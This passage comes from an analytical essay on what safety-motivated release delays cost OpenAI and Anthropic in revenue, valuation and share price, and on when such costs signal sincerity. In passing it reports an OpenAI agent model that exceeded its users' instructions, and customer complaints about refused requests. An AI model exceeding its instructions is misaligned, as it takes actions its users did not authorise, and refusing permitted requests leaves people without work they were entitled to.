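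Shelving the model probably explains only part of the shortfall. If OpenAI had expected a run rate of a little over $60 billion, it missed by about $12 billion. A model that added 10% to revenue would have made up $5 billion of that. On the same assumption, OpenAI lost between $0.24 billion and $0.67 billion in sales during the two and a half to seven weeks before GPT-6.2 appeared. Customers might also have disliked GPT-6.1 Astra, since an agent that exceeds its instructions is a nuisance to its user.

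Price cuts complicate the comparison further, because revenue can stay flat while customers use the models more. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI had cut the prices of its cheaper models and told investors that usage rose as a result.

OpenAI also had trouble raising money. It sought at least $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation, then lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion in October. NDTV's *OpenAI Raises $11 Billion At $1.25 Trillion Valuation* reports that the first part of the round brought in about $11 billion and that the total might reach $20 billion.

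OpenAI lowered its valuation to $1.25 trillion within weeks of the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, but the published accounts give other reasons. Rai (2026), in *Why is OpenAI lowering its valuation to $1.25 trn*, cites investors who doubted that spending on data centres would pay off, had already put large sums into AI companies, or wanted to see how the market priced Anthropic first. The lower valuation was still nearly 50% above the March valuation of $852 billion.

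OpenAI may have given up more by postponing its initial public offering. *OpenAI shifts valuation to $1.25 trillion as funding talks near final stage* (Ghaffary and Torrence, 2026) reports that the company cited its work on safety. Altman had said in September that going public this year would be "ill-advised". Anthropic raised $81 billion from its offering in November, so a large sum was at stake. But OpenAI was losing far more money than Anthropic and had less revenue, which would have been a good reason to wait regardless of safety. It can still sell the shares in 2027, perhaps at a better price.

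### Anthropic's shares before and after the November essay

Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each, and they began trading on November 19.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| November 19 | Opened at $111.50, closed at $97.17 | The Nasdaq index fell 2.3% |
| November 25 | Fell as low as $73.85 | |
| November 27 | Closed at $91.88 | Second daily rise in a row |
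| November 30 | Closed at $106.45 | Amodei's essay; the Nasdaq rose 1.45% |
| December 2 | Closed at $111.78 | |
| December 3 | Closed at $121.04, a record | |

The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, the Associated Press reported, but they were already recovering, so the rise may not have been a reward for the pause. They had gained 11% on Friday, November 27, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). The price rose $32.60 between the low of November 25 and the close on November 30, and $18.03 of that came before the essay.

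Investors had other reasons to buy on November 30. Index funds had to add the shares that day, and *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* also mentions rumours of strong November revenue and reports that Anthropic was about to announce a finding on encryption security. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), another German report, adds that the security companies Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare rose 10 to 12% the same day, which Anthropic's training schedule would not explain. It concludes that nobody can prove the essay caused the rise.

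Part of the news was also already public, because Anthropic had disclosed the training delay in its October prospectus. 정 (2026) suggests in a Korean market report, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, that the safety measures increased confidence in the company but that bargain-hunters also helped push the price up. Both may be true, and the rise at least makes it unlikely that the pause badly alarmed investors.

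The earlier falls in Anthropic's valuation are no better evidence that the training delay hurt the company. Prospective buyers valued it at up to $2 trillion in early October, but at $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion by early November, after it had disclosed the delay. The Paypers attributes the drop to a briefing on Anthropic's finances and to a 6.4% fall in the Nasdaq 100 on November 5. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), the broader Nasdaq index fell more than 11% between early October and the flotation. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) describes investors who had begun to doubt that spending on AI would pay for itself.

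Scripps News reported that Anthropic's value had fallen from $2 trillion on its first day of trading to around $1.3 trillion before the essay, but the two figures appear to count shares differently. NDTV's *Anthropic IPO Raises $81.3 Billion. Stock Soars, Then Slips. What Comes Next?* puts the company's value at the first day's close at nearly $1.3 trillion counting only existing shares, and about $1.75 trillion including shares it may have to issue later.

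The shares continued to react to news unrelated to safety. They reached a record high on December 3, then fell about 3% overnight after the report on OpenAI's flat revenue, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026). The price moves too much and too often for a few days of trading to show what investors think a six-week delay is worth.

### Researchers, recruits, customers and governments

Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 earned it trust among people concerned with AI safety, but the company had lost much of that trust by the time it announced the November pause. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with it in recent months. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and on the day of the flotation more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to call for a ban on recursive self-improvement.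 The pause on releases does little to meet that demand, because Anthropic can still use its models to build better ones. The company's 14-day wait addresses the protesters' concern directly but falls far short of a ban.

Amodei claims that responsible practices help Anthropic recruit. He writes that the company has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many joined because of some practice they admired. This is plausible, and Google's loss of Shazeer and De Freitas shows that release decisions can matter to staff. But people who have just accepted a job have reason to praise their new employer, and his account would omit those who went elsewhere to ship products faster. He also doesn't say how many recruits mentioned a delayed model rather than safety research or other policies.

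Business customers may prefer a supplier that avoids accidents. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst calls safety central to Anthropic's brand but tells investors to watch whether safeguards slow its products or limit what it can charge for. Customer complaints about refused requests and stored data are easier to find than evidence that anyone bought Claude because Anthropic had withheld a model.

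The company's warnings have also drawn political criticism. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, accuses Amodei of using fear to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily follow, and the investor Gavin Baker blames him for turning the public against AI. Amodei replied that the public distrusts AI mainly because the industry has not delivered the benefits it promised. If Baker is right, a developer's warnings may also hurt its competitors, for example if they add to local opposition to data centres.

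### When a cost is evidence of sincerity

A costly delay is evidence of a company's sincerity only if an insincere company would not have made it. Suppose a delay costs $750 million in sales but earns $500 million worth of goodwill. A company interested only in money would lose $250 million by waiting, so it would release the model. For a company that would also give up $400 million to avoid the harm, waiting is worth $150 million more than it costs, so it would wait. Outsiders could then tell from the delay which kind of company they were dealing with. If the goodwill were worth $800 million, both companies would wait, and outsiders could not use the delay to tell them apart.

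The relevant cost is the one the company expected when it decided to delay, and this weakens the argument based on Claude. In the summer of 2022, few people expected a chatbot to gain 100 million users in two months, so Anthropic may have thought it was giving up much less than ChatGPT's success later suggested. A sales forecast from the time would be stronger evidence than Amodei's later description.

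In April 2026, Anthropic had eager customers and knew that some would pay high prices for its best model. It could reasonably expect that restricting Mythos Preview for several months would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, though it could also expect publicity and the gratitude of large companies. OpenAI's decision to sell GPT-6 Astra without its most advanced hacking abilities probably cost less, since most customers didn't need them. OpenAI may have been just as sincere, but the lower cost gives outsiders less reason to believe it was.

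The revenue lost on GPT-2, Voice Engine and gpt-oss was too small to show much about what delays cost. For GPT-6.1 Astra, it is unclear whether the delay lowered or raised revenue, because selling an unreliable agent might have lost OpenAI more customers than waiting did.

Anthropic took some risk with its November announcement. Its shares had fallen below the offer price five days earlier, and Amodei could not have known that they would rise. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had warned in June that some investors might value the company less because it is a public benefit corporation, legally required to balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic used its October prospectus to play down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and to tell investors that it would not slow down on its own. Pausing releases on its own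 five weeks later went against that message, which makes the pause somewhat more credible.

The cost of the pause depends on whether it postpones a model that would otherwise have launched. An analyst quoted in MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* estimated a run rate of $81 billion for the end of October. At that rate, if the pause postpones a model that would have added 10% to sales, Anthropic loses more than $0.9 billion every six weeks. If the next model would not have been ready before the classifiers, the pause costs almost nothing. Amodei has called the delays "costly" without naming the models or their original launch dates, so outsiders can't yet tell which case is closer to the truth.
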